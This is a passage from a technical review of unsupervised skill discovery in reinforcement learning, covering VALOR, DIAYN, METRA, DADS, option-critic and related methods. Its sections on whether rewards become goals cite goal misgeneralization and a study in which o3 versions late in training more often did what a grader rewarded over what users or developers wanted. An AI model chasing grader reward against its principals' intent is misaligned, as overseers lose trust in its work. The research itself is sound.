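Achiam and colleagues compared the methods by training 64 skills with each on several simulated bodies, both with and without the curriculum. They repeated the training with three random seeds, giving 192 behaviors per body and setting. All the methods used the same policy-gradient algorithm, which directly raises the probability of actions that precede high reward. Training episodes lasted 250 steps, but scoring episodes lasted 1,000 because the extra length made differences between behaviors clearer.

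The scores measured how far half cheetah, ant and a snake-like swimmer traveled, and how many full turns ant made. The three methods did about equally well. All of them learned to move half cheetah and ant at various speeds and in various directions, but few swimmer skills traveled any meaningful distance. DIAYN was somewhat more likely than the other two to learn skills that reach a fixed state and stay there.

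VALOR and VIC both settled into fixed states less often than DIAYN. Because VIC's decoder receives only the final state, the difference more likely comes from DIAYN's reward at every step than from VALOR's decoder. A DIAYN skill earns more by reaching a recognizable state early and staying there. The comparison also can't separate VALOR's two innovations, decoding whole trajectories and decoding changes in state, because only VALOR's decoder received changes instead of the states themselves. Achiam and colleagues caution that their results are not definitive. Their DIAYN skills moved less than those Eysenbach and colleagues had reported, which they attribute to the different learning algorithm.

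They also tried replacing the decoder with fixed rewards, one per label, for moving the state in a random direction. On half cheetah, each run produced little more than one way of running forward and one of running backward. The swimmer barely moved, and no ant skill behaved consistently. Training on a single random reward gave no better behavior, so the number of skills was not the main problem. The learned decoder was evidently more useful than arbitrary fixed rewards.

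### Hundreds of behaviors, and a toddler

With the maximum number of labels raised to 1,024, a point-mass agent learned hundreds of behaviors that the decoder could distinguish. Achiam and colleagues warn that this does not necessarily mean the agent could do more, because the curriculum may only have divided existing behaviors more finely among the labels. In earlier trials, they had noticed that a more powerful decoder more easily detected differences too small for a person to see.

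Results were mixed for more complex bodies. A simulated hand with 20 controls mastered 64 skills in fewer than 2,000 training iterations. Some looked natural, such as pointing or bringing the thumb and forefinger together, and others would have been painful for a real hand. The "toddler", a humanoid with 35 controls and a state of 335 numbers, had learned only 40 behaviors after 15,000 iterations, and none resembled natural crawling or walking.

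Achiam and colleagues attribute this to the objective, which does not favor movements that people consider natural. Those movements are a tiny fraction of what such a body can do.

### Going to a place and moving in a circle

The paper's stated aim in decoding trajectories is to encourage skills like "move in a circle" instead of "go to X". The direction check tests whether a skill changes its means to reach the same outcome. It is easier to apply to "go to X", because a tester can block the direct route to X, as with the walled-up hallway, and see whether the agent finds another.

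When a skill moves the agent in a circle, it isn't obvious what the outcome is. If the outcome is one particular circle on the floor, the agent should return to that circle after being pushed off it. If the outcome is circular motion anywhere, the agent can carry on from its new position, and a better test would be to disable one of the ant's legs and see whether it finds another gait that still turns. The circle's location doesn't affect VALOR's decoder, because the same circle produces the same changes in position anywhere. Achiam and colleagues ran no such test on individual skills. They put VALOR's ant in a maze with obstacles, but a trained higher-level policy steered it there.

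Park, Cho and colleagues (2025) argue in *Periodic Skill Discovery* that existing methods favor learning where to go over learning how to behave. Their method directly rewards movements that repeat. The skill variable is a number L, and a network learns to map the agent's states onto a circle of diameter L, placing states that are L steps apart at opposite points. One lap therefore takes 2L steps. The reward is highest when each step covers a distance of L sin(π/2L) on the circle. For L = 10, this distance is 1.56 and the movement repeats every 20 steps.

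This circle is in the network's internal representation, not a path on the floor, so the repeated motion may be the cycle of a gait. The skill has no final state to reach and succeeds only by continuing, so a behavior can have a precise training target without an endpoint.

### Does a pseudo-reward amount to a goal?

Once z is fixed, DIAYN's pseudo-reward is an ordinary reward function, high in some states and low in others. A skill trained on this reward learns to reach the states where the discriminator recognizes the skill, so there is a good argument for calling those states its goal.

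Choi, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Variational Empowerment as Representation Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning*, make the connection exact. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the designer gives the policy a target state and rewards it for getting close. Suppose z is itself a target state, and the discriminator is not a learned network but a fixed bell curve (a Gaussian) centered on the agent's current state s, with width σ. The logarithm of a Gaussian is a squared distance, so

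log q(z|s) = −‖z − s‖² / 2σ² + constant

With σ = 1, an agent scores highest when s = z and 12.5 less when it is 5 units from its target. Maximizing mutual information with this discriminator is the same as learning to reach goals, so goal-conditioned learning is a special case of mutual-information learning in which the discriminator is chosen in advance. DIAYN learns its discriminator, so Choi and colleagues call its skills "latent goals".

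Choi and colleagues also used the connection to adapt a technique from goal-conditioned learning to DIAYN. In the original technique, an agent that misses its target can still learn from the attempt by treating the place it reached as the target. In their version, the discriminator predicts a label from the final state, and they train the policy as if it had received that label. On a simulated humanoid with 1,000 skills, the discriminator's accuracy rose from 10 to 76 percent.

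But the same experiment shows that a latent goal may have little to do with a goal in the usual sense. Choi and colleagues also gave the humanoid target states to match, and used the discriminator to translate each one into a label. With 1,000 skills, the relabeling made the agent much better at reaching states that the discriminator assigned to the right label, but it raised the squared error in matching the target velocities from 0.33 to 1.57.

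The derivation also assumes a discriminator that takes single states as input, so it suits DIAYN better than VALOR. The equivalent for VALOR would be a goal of producing a certain kind of trajectory, such as moving in a circle, but "goal" would then mean anything a decoder can recognize.

### Turner's reply

A deeper objection is that a reward function describes how an agent was trained, not what it pursues. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward strengthens certain actions in certain situations, and that an agent doesn't come to value reward merely because reward shaped it. In his example, a person presses a button to reward an AI whenever it puts trash in a can. The AI's network is processing trash and cans at the time, so training strengthens tendencies such as grabbing trash when it comes into view, and these tendencies need not involve the button.

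One objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, so it should eventually produce agents that seek reward. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for everything that reliably accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in the environment, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects.

The essay's argument is about policy-gradient methods, so it applies quite directly to VALOR, which uses one. VALOR's policy receives the state and the label as inputs but never the decoder's output. A skill that circles to the left earned reward because the decoder recognized it, but the policy may contain only a tendency to keep turning left. There is therefore little reason to think the skill is aimed at being recognized.

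Turner's argument leaves open whether the skill pursues something else. His trash-collecting AI might well come to aim at clean rooms, and a "go to X" skill might similarly aim at X. The argument is also less secure for language models, which can know what a grader is before reinforcement learning begins. Turner says in the essay that he had not yet analyzed this case. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, taught versions of OpenAI's o3 model that their grader rewarded one thing and their users or developers wanted another. Versions from later in training were more inclined to do what the grader rewarded. A VALOR policy starts from random weights, so it has no prior knowledge of graders.

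### Changing the environment after training

Agents with different goals can behave identically during training. The standard example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent must avoid obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the coin was always at the end of the level during training, and the agents learned to get there. When the experimenters moved the coin, agents often missed it and ran skillfully on to the end. The reward was for reaching the coin, but during training an agent that simply headed for the end of the level earned it too.

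VALOR's skills have a similar ambiguity. A point-mass skill that always starts at (0, 0) and ends at (1, 0) may have learned to go to (1, 0) or to move one unit to the right. Starting it at (0, 1) would distinguish the two, because it would still end at (1, 0) if it had learned the place, but at (1, 1) if it had learned the movement. The decoder could identify the skill from the movement at either start, since the changes in position are the same. Training from many starting points would probably favor the movement, because going to a fixed place would produce different changes from each start.

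*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) uses a similar idea to define agents in general. Roughly, an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A fixed skill that keeps pushing against a new wall does not adapt in this way. If further training taught it to go around the wall, the adapting system would be the skill together with its learning algorithm.

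An agent that fails in a changed environment may still be pursuing the same outcome but lack the competence to reach it, so a failure is harder to interpret than a success. In *Learning Transferable Skills using Goal-Conditioned Bisimulation*, Abbasfar, Azimmohseni and Rohban (2026) froze the skills of a maze-walking ant and trained a controller to choose among them. The skills came from HILP, a method that rewards movement in a given direction on a learned map of travel times. The agents succeeded in 72 percent of attempts at new tasks in the original maze, but in only 45 percent of attempts in mazes with new layouts. Abbasfar and colleagues attribute the drop to skills that had memorized the original layout.

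They then trained skills using only the features that affect how movement works, and success in new layouts rose to 84 percent. These skills did better because they were simple movements that work in any maze, such as heading steadily in one direction, and the controller handled reaching the goal. An agent can therefore adapt well to a new environment even if none of its skills would pass the direction check. Testing a skill requires holding z fixed, changing the environment and checking whether the agent finds another way using that skill alone.

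## Limits of mutual information and the objectives that followed

With K equally likely skills, mutual information cannot exceed log K, which is 4.16 nats for 64 skills. Once the skills are fully recognizable, no change in behavior can raise the score, so 64 skills that stop a centimeter apart can score as well as 64 that stop ten meters apart.

Park, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, trace this to the fact that mutual information stays the same under any invertible transformation of the states, such as a change of scale. Suppose the skills z = −1 and z = 1 move a robot to opposite sides of its starting point, and the discriminator guesses z from the robot's position s, in meters, using a function μ(s). It can get both skills exactly right with μ(s) = 100s if they stop at ±0.01, or with μ(s) = 0.1s if they stop at ±10. Because the discriminator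 can rescale the positions in this way, the robot earns no extra reward by traveling farther.

Noise sets a minimum separation between skills. If random pushes move the robot by several centimeters, skills one centimeter apart will overlap and the discriminator will make mistakes. Beyond that minimum, there is no reason to separate the skills further, and small movements are usually easier to learn. Park and colleagues report that on the ant, DIAYN with continuous skills learned only to hold different poses, as did DADS, a related method that predicts what each skill will do.

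### Why agents stay near the start

Training can also miss far-reaching skills that would score as well as the ones it finds. *Explore, Discover and Learn* tested this in two-dimensional mazes, with ten skills and an agent that observes only its own position. In a maze with narrow bottlenecks, two standard forms of mutual-information learning produced skills that mostly visited different parts of the starting room. They reached no farther than an untrained policy acting at random.

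The paper's explanation starts with the pseudo-reward. With N skills, this reward reaches its maximum of log N in familiar states that only one skill visits. The paper assumes that in a state no skill has visited, the discriminator assigns equal probability to every skill, which makes the reward zero. With ten skills, the agent therefore earns up to 2.30 per step in familiar states and nothing for entering a new one.

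Real networks do not go back to guessing uniformly in unfamiliar states. In the maze, the trained discriminator extended its boundaries between skills into areas the agent had never entered. A skill could have earned full reward there too, but no more than it already earned, so the agent still had no incentive to explore.

The proposed remedy separates exploration from skill learning:

1. Explore: collect states from all over the environment, using an exploration algorithm or an oracle that can supply any valid state.
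2. Discover: train an autoencoder to compress these states into ten codes. Each code becomes a skill, and the decoder q(s|z) describes which states belong to it.
3. Learn: train the policy with the reward log q(s|z), which stays fixed, so that each skill goes to its own states.

The resulting skills spread over the whole maze and depended much less on where the agent started. A designer could steer them by choosing the states in step 1. For example, when the oracle supplied only states from the right side of a tree-shaped maze, all the skills went there.

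The objective is still mutual information, so ten skills that divide up the whole maze score log 10, the same as ten skills that divide up one room. The better coverage comes from the states collected in step 1, the method's weakest step. The exploration algorithm failed in the maze with bottlenecks, so the skills that covered that maze relied on an oracle. Learning them also required a technique for escaping dead ends, because the decoder measured straight-line distance through walls.

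### Which skills mutual information selects

*The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) works out which skills maximizing mutual information would produce if exploration and optimization were both perfect. It represents each policy by the share of time the policy spends in each state, with later steps discounted. In an environment with three states, a policy that splits its time equally between the first two is the point (0.5, 0.5, 0). Any mixture of achievable points is also achievable, so together they form a polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners.

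If reward depends only on the state, a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of these shares. With rewards of 1, 0 and 3 for the three states, the policy above earns 0.5 on average. A weighted sum over a polytope reaches its maximum at a corner, so every reward function has an optimal policy at some corner. Every corner is also optimal for some reward function.

Mutual information can be written in the same terms:

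I(S;Z) = E[KL(ρ(s|z) ‖ ρ(s))]

Here ρ(s|z) is the distribution of states that skill z visits, and ρ(s) is the average of these distributions over all skills. The score is highest when the skills are as far as possible from that average, which puts them at corners. Any corner policy is optimal for some reward, however the policy was produced, so every skill that mutual information selects is also optimal for some reward. This optimality is therefore not evidence that the skill pursues that reward.

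Maximizing mutual information doesn't find all the corners. Eysenbach and colleagues show that the selected skills must all be equally far from the average, which limits the number of distinct skills to the number of states unless the corners are arranged in a special way. The number of corners can be as high as the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. With ten states and four actions, there can be up to 1,048,576 corners but at most 10 distinct skills. An agent that can only pick one of its skills will therefore do worse than the optimum on many tasks. Adding labels won't help, because the extra labels will duplicate existing skills.

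The average of the skills is useful in a different way. Maximizing mutual information also brings the average as close as possible to whichever policy is farthest from it:

max I(S;Z) = min over ρ(s) of max over z of KL(ρ(s|z) ‖ ρ(s))

The skills' average state distribution is like a fire station placed so that the longest drive is as short as possible. For example, if an agent can spend all its time in any one of three states, the three skills are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), where each number is the fraction of time spent in a state. Their average is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and the KL divergence from each skill to it is log 3 = 1.10. Starting from (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) instead would raise the divergence for two of the skills to log 10 = 2.30.

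Eysenbach and colleagues prove that this average is the best starting point for an unknown task, in that it minimizes the sum of two terms under the worst possible reward function. The terms are the reward the agent misses out on and the divergence between its final distribution over states and the one it started from. An agent can start from the average by drawing a skill at random and running it.

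This model of adaptation is idealized, as the paper acknowledges. The agent moves straight from one distribution to another, without collecting data or working out how to change its network. The theorem also doesn't explain DIAYN's fine-tuning results, because those agents started from the single best skill rather than from the average.

The divergence ignores the distance between states. It compares how much time two policies spend in each state, so a policy that stays in one cell differs as much from a policy that stays in the next cell as from one that stays in a cell at the other end of the building.

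### LSD: reward for distance traveled

Lipschitz-constrained Skill Discovery (LSD) brings in distance by modifying VIC's objective. A network φ maps each state to a vector with as many dimensions as z, and the discriminator guesses that z is the change in φ from the first state to the last. With a Gaussian discriminator, the objective separates into two parts:

−½ E‖z − (φ(s_T) − φ(s₀))‖² = E[(φ(s_T) − φ(s₀))ᵀz] − ½ E‖φ(s_T) − φ(s₀)‖² + constant

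The product with z rewards movement in the direction of z, and the squared length penalizes moving far. Park and colleagues drop the penalty. On its own, that would let φ produce arbitrarily large numbers without the agent moving at all, so they add a constraint:

‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖ for all states x and y

The network can now shrink distances but not exaggerate them. If z has length 1, moving one centimeter earns at most 0.01 and moving ten meters earns up to 10. The limit of log K is gone. The change in φ over an episode is the sum of its changes at each step, so the agent can receive the reward step by step:

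r = (φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀz

LSD covered more of the state space than earlier methods in five simulated environments and performed best on seven downstream tasks, including one in which a humanoid had to reach several goals in order.

A straight-line distance depends on which quantities make up the state and on their units. A robot arm can change its state a great deal by waving its gripper without touching the object in front of it. *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2023) found that LSD's skills did this. The paper's method, CSD, and the later METRA both keep LSD's reward but replace the distance that limits φ.

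| Method | What limits the change in φ between two states |
|---|---|
| LSD | The straight-line distance between them |
| CSD | How unusual the transition is for the current skills |
| METRA | The number of steps needed to get from one to the other |

### CSD: reward for unusual changes

CSD trains a model to predict the next state from the current one, as a Gaussian with mean μ(s) and covariance Σ(s). The distance measures how far the actual next state is from that prediction, relative to the usual variation:

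d(s,s′) = (s′ − μ(s))ᵀ Σ(s)⁻¹ (s′ − μ(s))

Suppose the gripper's position typically deviates from the prediction by 5 centimeters and the object's by 0.1 centimeters. A deviation of 1 centimeter then counts as (1/5)² = 0.04 for the gripper and (1/0.1)² = 100 for the object. Once the agent regularly moves the object, these movements are less unusual and count as a smaller distance, so the reward shifts to something else. In a simulated kitchen, the agent first learned to move a sliding cabinet and later other objects, such as a kettle and a microwave.

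Park and colleagues trained 16 skills in the kitchen, which has 13 built-in tasks. They ran 50 episodes with randomly drawn skills and counted a task as learned if at least one episode completed it. CSD learned an average of 10 tasks, compared with 4 for DIAYN, 2 for LSD and none for DADS. Because a single success was enough, the count doesn't measure how reliably the skills complete a task.

In three robot-arm environments, only CSD learned to move the object when all the methods received the full state. Rescaling LSD's inputs by how much each one varies did not produce the same result, so CSD's learned distance appears to be necessary. Park and colleagues note that CSD may miss skills that involve moving slowly because it favors large changes.

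### METRA: reward for distance in time

Straight-line distance is even less useful when the state is a camera image, because the difference between two images' pixels need not reflect how hard it is to get from one scene to the other. Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, use temporal distance instead, the smallest number of steps that leads from one state to another. Their objective is

maximize E[Σₜ (φ(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ))ᵀz]

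subject to ‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖ ≤ 1 for all adjacent states s and s′

where adjacent states are one step apart. It is enough to constrain adjacent states, because if each step changes φ by at most 1, a path of k steps changes it by at most k. With z of length 1, a pose that the ant can reach in 5 steps earns no more than 5 in total, however recognizable it is. A place 150 steps away can earn up to 150.

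Park and colleagues derive the objective by replacing the Kullback–Leibler divergence in mutual information with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. In training, the agent draws z and runs the policy for an episode. It then updates φ to increase the objective, with a penalty for breaking the constraint, adjusts the penalty's weight, and trains the policy on the same per-step reward as LSD.

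Because φ has few dimensions, they have to represent the changes that take longest. An ant can change its leg positions in a few time steps but needs many to cross the floor, so a two-dimensional φ represents roughly where the ant is. This resembles principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. Park and colleagues prove that the two are equivalent under several simplifying assumptions, with variation measured in time.

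The objective gives a skill zero total reward if it ends in exactly the state where it began, whatever route it took, because the changes in φ add up to φ(s_T) − φ(s₀). VALOR's "move in a circle" skill would therefore do badly. Distance in φ is also the same in both directions, even when the trip takes more steps one way than the other. If an agent can drop off a ledge in one step but needs 100 to climb back, φ can place the top and bottom at most 1 apart.

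Park and colleagues compared METRA with 11 earlier methods in five environments. In the locomotion environments, they measured coverage by counting how many grid cells on the ground the agent visited. METRA had the best coverage in most environments, and it was the only method that learned varied locomotion for a four-legged robot and a humanoid from 64 × 64 pixel images alone. Methods that seek out new states without learning skills did poorly even on the ant, whose joints can take a practically endless number of new configurations.

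Counting cells favors a method that rewards travel, since a backflip on the spot adds nothing to the count. METRA's skills also did best or close to best on each of five tasks in which a second policy learned to choose among the skills.

The network φ also makes it possible to reach a goal state g without further training, by choosing the skill that points toward it:

z = (φ(g) − φ(s)) / ‖φ(g) − φ(s)‖

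The goal itself still has to come from outside the skills.

### Is METRA still mutual-information learning?

In *Can a MISL Fly?* (MISL stands for mutual information skill learning), Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024) argue that METRA's success doesn't require the Wasserstein distance. They note that METRA's constraint should hold for every pair of adjacent states, but the implementation uses a single penalty weight for all pairs and so enforces it only on average. After long training on the ant, the average squared change in φ per step was 0.988, close to the predicted 1, but individual changes varied widely, so in practice φ doesn't strictly respect temporal distance.

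They then compare METRA with a known lower bound on the mutual information between a skill and a pair of successive states:

I(S,S′;Z) ≥ E[(φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀz] − E[log E exp((φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀz′)]

In the subtracted part, z′ is a skill drawn at random. The bound is high when each step matches the skill that produced it better than skills in general. For small steps, the subtracted part is approximately ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖²/2d, where d is the number of dimensions of z. METRA's penalty has the same form. With d = 2, the predicted coefficient is 0.25, and Zheng and colleagues measured 0.23. Training φ on the bound gave the same coverage on the ant as METRA's objective.

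METRA's reward for the policy, however, leaves out the subtracted part of the bound. For a step that points exactly in the direction of a two-dimensional z, increasing the step's length in φ from 1 to 10 raises the complete bound only from 0.76 to 2.06, but it raises METRA's reward from 1 to 10. Leaving out the subtraction therefore gives the agent a strong incentive to make large moves. When Zheng and colleagues put the subtracted part back into the policy's reward in their own method, the agent failed to discover skills.

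Mutual information accounts well for how METRA learns φ, but its exploration depends on an additional bonus. The results are better evidence for a simpler algorithm than for the original objective, which fails in these experiments too.

The simpler algorithm, contrastive successor features (CSF), trains φ directly on the bound and trains the policy on METRA's reward. In tests with ten random seeds, it matched METRA's coverage on four of six tasks, did much better on a robot that pushes objects around a bin, and did worse on the four-legged robot. It reached goals slightly less well than METRA on three tasks and better on the ant.

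CSF and METRA are both sensitive to the number of dimensions in z, CSF more so. Both can cover an open floor well, but neither worked consistently in a small game with five rooms joined by corridors, where the layout changed and the agent could see only part of it. Zheng and colleagues suspect that these features and the game's discrete actions caused the difficulty.

### UpSkill: distinct answers from a language model

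UpSkill, which trains a language model to answer differently under different strategy numbers, is an adaptation of CSF. For a problem x, a strategy z and an answer made up of tokens y₁, y₂, …, the reward for being distinctive is

r = Σₜ log [p(yₜ|x,z,y₍<t₎) / p̄(yₜ|x,y₍<t₎)]

where y₍<t₎ is the answer so far and p̄ is the average of the model's probabilities over all N strategies. The average includes the current strategy with a weight of 1/N, so no token can earn more than log N. With five strategies, that is 1.61.

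The mutual information between the strategy and the whole answer can't exceed 1.61 either, but the reward can, because it is summed over tokens and p̄ weights all the strategies equally at every token, even after the opening words have revealed which one is in use. A 100-token answer could in principle earn 161. The average reward is an upper bound on the mutual information, though Shah and colleagues treat it as an estimate. The model earns reward for staying distinctive throughout an answer, much as a DIAYN skill does for being recognizable at every step.

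Two text answers can also differ in wording but use the same method, just as two skills can be only a centimeter apart. If a model solves a problem half the time, two independent attempts will include a correct one with probability 0.75. Two strategies that succeed with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 also average one half, but trying both will produce a correct answer with probability 0.91. If the strategies differ only in wording and each succeeds half the time, the probability stays at 0.75.

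Shah and colleagues prove that the improvement over several attempts has lower and upper bounds that rise with mutual information. The proof assumes that the strategies together reproduce the original model's distribution of answers, and that the more a strategy changes that distribution, the more it changes the chance of success. The second assumption rules out strategies that differ only in wording, so the theorem can't show that training will avoid them.

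The experiments give some reason to think that UpSkill varies more than the wording of answers. Even without access to correct answers during training, it could raise the share of problems that Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B solved in at least one of several attempts, which rewording alone would probably not do.

### What people still supply

Many methods described as unsupervised depend on the designer's choices about what matters. Designers commonly give the discriminator only part of the state. If it receives just the robot's position on the floor, the agent has to move the robot to make its skills distinguishable, but gains nothing from learning to flip or pose. In the robot-arm environments, earlier methods mostly failed unless the discriminator received only the object's coordinates, and LSD's original experiments there used this restriction. CSD did about as well without the restriction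 as the best earlier method did with it, and did better still with it.

METRA uses no such restriction, but its designers colored the floor so that the agent could tell from the images where it was. They also chose the form of the skills for each environment, such as two continuous dimensions for the humanoid and 24 discrete skills for the kitchen. The choice of distance matters more than either of these because it determines which differences between skills the objective rewards.

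People can also provide examples of what they want. In *Explore, Discover and Learn*, a user can specify the states that the skills should cover, which could come from recordings of people playing. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* uses reference motions to guide the search. Such examples show which movements people consider natural, information that VALOR's toddler lacked and that neither mutual information nor distance provides.

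LSD, CSD and METRA are still "unsupervised" in the usual narrow sense, because no one gives them a task reward or specifies which behavior belongs to which z. "Weakly supervised" would be more accurate once a person selects the states or motions to learn from. UpSkill combines both kinds of training when it also rewards correct answers, because people define success but training determines which strategy number leads to which way of solving a problem.

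## What chooses the skill

DIAYN draws one skill at random and keeps it for a whole episode. That is enough for learning skills, but clearing a row of hurdles or crossing a maze can take several skills in the right order, so the agent needs a selector that switches skills during the episode. The selector can be a second trained policy, a planner or, for skills stored as programs, a language model that looks them up. An agent can also learn its selector and its skills together, which makes it harder to separate choosing a skill from carrying it out.

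### A second policy over frozen skills

Eysenbach and colleagues froze their DIAYN skills and trained a second policy, the meta-controller, to choose among them. It receives the same observations as the skills, and each of its actions selects a skill to run for the next k steps. In one task, the half cheetah had to jump over hurdles 25 centimeters high and 3 meters apart, and the controller chose a skill every 10 steps. In another, the ant had to visit five waypoints at the corners of a 4-meter square, and the controller chose a skill every 100 steps. The ant earned a reward of +1 for each waypoint it reached in the right order.

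On both tasks, the hierarchy earned more reward than three agents that each learned a single policy, using TRPO (a policy-gradient method), soft actor-critic, or VIME (which adds a bonus for exploration). Those agents had no pretrained skills, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of choosing among skills from the benefit of practicing beforehand. The ant did even better when the discriminator had received only the ant's center of mass during discovery.

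*Variational Option Discovery Algorithms* reports a comparison with more controls. Achiam and colleagues put an ant in a maze with obstacles between it and the goal, and trained an upper policy over VALOR skills that stayed frozen. They compared this agent with three others:

- the same hierarchy with both levels trained from scratch
- the same hierarchy with a frozen random network in place of the skills
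- a single policy with no hierarchy

The VALOR agent learned about as well as the hierarchy trained from scratch and the single policy, and far better than the agent with the random network. Acting through the skills therefore neither helped nor hurt the upper policy. Since a single policy could learn this maze, a hierarchy had little to improve. The skills also came from one particularly good training run. Achiam and colleagues found no clear evidence that such hierarchies outperform policies trained for the task.

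### Choosing by predicted outcome

A meta-controller learns by trial and error which skill suits which state, and a new task means learning again. A planner can avoid this if it can predict where each skill leads. Sharma, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills*, train skills to have predictable effects and learn the predictor at the same time. Their method, DADS, maximizes the mutual information between the skill and the next state s′, given the current state s:

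I(s′;z|s) = H(s′|s) − H(s′|s,z)

The first term is large when the skills together lead from s to many different next states. The second is small when the next state is easy to predict for anyone who knows which skill is running. The same quantity is also an average log ratio:

I(s′;z|s) = E[log p(s′|s,z) − log p(s′|s)]

Neither probability is known. For p(s′|s,z), DADS substitutes a network q(s′|s,z), called the skill dynamics, which learns from the transitions the agent experiences. As with DIAYN's discriminator, the error is a Kullback–Leibler divergence and can't be negative, so the substitution gives a lower bound:

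I(s′;z|s) ≥ E[log q(s′|s,z) − log p(s′|s)]

For p(s′|s), DADS averages the network's predictions over L skills drawn from p(z). The reward for a transition is then

r = log q(s′|s,z) − log[(1/L) Σ q(s′|s,zᵢ)]

The average treats the skills as if they all visited s equally often, so this last step is only an approximation.

Suppose the four-room agent has four skills, one for each direction, and stands in the middle of a room. When it runs the "up" skill, it might move up, which has a probability of 2/3 under that skill and 1/9 under each of the others. The average over the four skills is 0.25, so the reward is log(0.667/0.25) = 0.98. If the agent moves in another direction instead, the reward is log(0.111/0.25) = −0.81. Weighted by how often each outcome happens, the reward averages 0.38, which is the mutual information in that state.

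Because the DADS reward depends on transitions, two skills can visit the same states and still be distinct. If the agent never slips, the clockwise and counterclockwise loops that received no reward from DIAYN would each receive log 2, or about 0.69, at every step. The DADS reward also favors predictable movement. It discourages a half cheetah from flipping because the landings are unpredictable, whereas DIAYN's half cheetah learned to flip.

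Once training ends, the skill dynamics allow an agent to plan for any task whose reward it can compute from predicted states:

1. Draw many candidate plans, each a short sequence of skills held for a fixed number of steps.
2. Predict the states each plan would lead to, and add up the task reward.
3. Move the distribution of plans toward those with high predicted reward, and repeat a few times.
4. Run the first skill of the resulting plan, observe the new state and plan again.

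In step 3, a plan with predicted reward Rₖ receives the weight

exp(λRₖ) / Σⱼ exp(λRⱼ)

where λ sets how strongly the better plans dominate. With λ = 1 and two plans worth −2 and −3, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. This is the same softmax that *An ML interpretation of Shard Theory* uses for competing shards, but the numbers that compete here are predictions of task reward, not activations belonging to the skills.

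### DADS in simulation and on real robots

Sharma and colleagues tested the planner on a simulated ant that had to reach goals up to 15 meters away along each axis. Without training on the task, the planner did better than a leading method that learned to predict the effects of individual actions, even when that method had trained on the test goal. Choosing skills from a continuous range worked better than choosing from a fixed list.

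A policy trained by reinforcement learning to reach goals within 10 meters along each axis got suddenly worse beyond that range, whereas the planner's performance declined gradually with distance. When reward came only at the goal, the trained policy failed, but the planner did about as well as with continuous feedback, up to a distance of about 20 meters.

Sharma and colleagues then replaced the planner with a meta-controller. It learned to reach goals with DADS skills but not with DIAYN skills, even though both methods were set up to distinguish skills by the ant's position. They attribute the failure to variance in the DIAYN skills, since the same skill took the ant to quite different places on different attempts. With DADS skills, the meta-controller eventually matched the planner, but needed 200,000 more samples for each goal.

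The failure with DIAYN skills is hard to reconcile with the waypoint experiment, in which a meta-controller used them successfully. Distance may explain some of the difference. Eysenbach and colleagues used waypoints at most 4 meters apart, and an unreliable skill drifts further off course on a longer trip. They also modified the ant to make it more stable.

In *Emergent Real-World Robotic Skills via Unsupervised Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Sharma, Ahn and colleagues (2020) applied DADS to real four-legged robots. The new version reuses old data, which made it up to four times as efficient in simulation. Training took about 300,000 samples and 20 hours of robot time over three days. The robots learned to stay upright within an hour, had a regular gait after five or six hours, and could reliably walk in different directions after about 16.

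Skills drawn at random moved a robot an average of 2.17 meters in ten seconds, and it fell in one of 20 trials. The planner then steered a robot to a goal without further training, although the paper shows example runs and gives no success rate. The robots had no task reward, but people helped them get up, tightened their screws and sometimes replaced their motors. The designers also limited the skill dynamics to predicting the robot's position on the floor.

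### Learning when to stop

DADS holds each skill for a fixed number of steps. *The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) instead learns when to stop each option (the rule β), the policy inside each option, and the policy μ that chooses among options, all together from the task's reward. The designer specifies only the number of options, and every option can start in any state.

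Suppose option o is running when the agent arrives in state s′. The option either continues or stops, in which case μ chooses again, so the expected value on arrival is

U(o,s′) = (1 − β(s′)) Q(s′,o) + β(s′) V(s′)

Here Q(s′,o) is the value of continuing the option, and V(s′) is the average value of the options μ would select. Raising β(s′) by a small amount changes U by that amount times V(s′) − Q(s′,o). If Q(s′,o) is 0.8 and V(s′) is 0.6, raising β(s′) by 0.1 lowers U by 0.02, so learning makes the option less likely to stop there. If Q(s′,o) is 0.5 instead, learning makes it more likely to stop.

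Bacon and colleagues tested the method in the four rooms with the goal in the east doorway, then moved the goal to a random place in the lower right room after 1,000 episodes. The option-critic agent learned the original task about as quickly as two agents that learned only single steps, and it recovered faster than they did after the goal moved. Its options tended to stop near doorways, even though no one had marked the doorways as special.

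### Why learned options collapse

With longer training, options often stop being useful as options. Klissarov and colleagues report that either every option shrinks to a single step or one option runs through every episode. Bacon and colleagues attribute this to single actions being enough to solve any such task optimally. The reward therefore doesn't favor longer-lasting behavior.

The stopping rule makes shrinkage likely. If μ always selects the option with the highest value, then V(s′) equals that value and no option can be worth more than choosing again. Learning therefore never lowers β, and it raises β wherever another option looks even slightly better, including when the difference is only estimation error.

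The opposite outcome involves the same feedback that made VIC's skill distribution collapse. Eysenbach and colleagues point out that a selector trained together with its options avoids the bad ones, which then can't improve, so one option may end up learning the whole task.

A common remedy is a deliberation cost η, a penalty for stopping. The agent then learns to stop an option only when continuing is worse than choosing again by more than η. *When Waiting is not an Option* (2017) reports that with this penalty, options lasted longer, suited particular situations and ended at intersections, where the agent had a high-level decision to make. If η is too low it has no effect, and if it is too high the agent stays committed to an option that no longer works.

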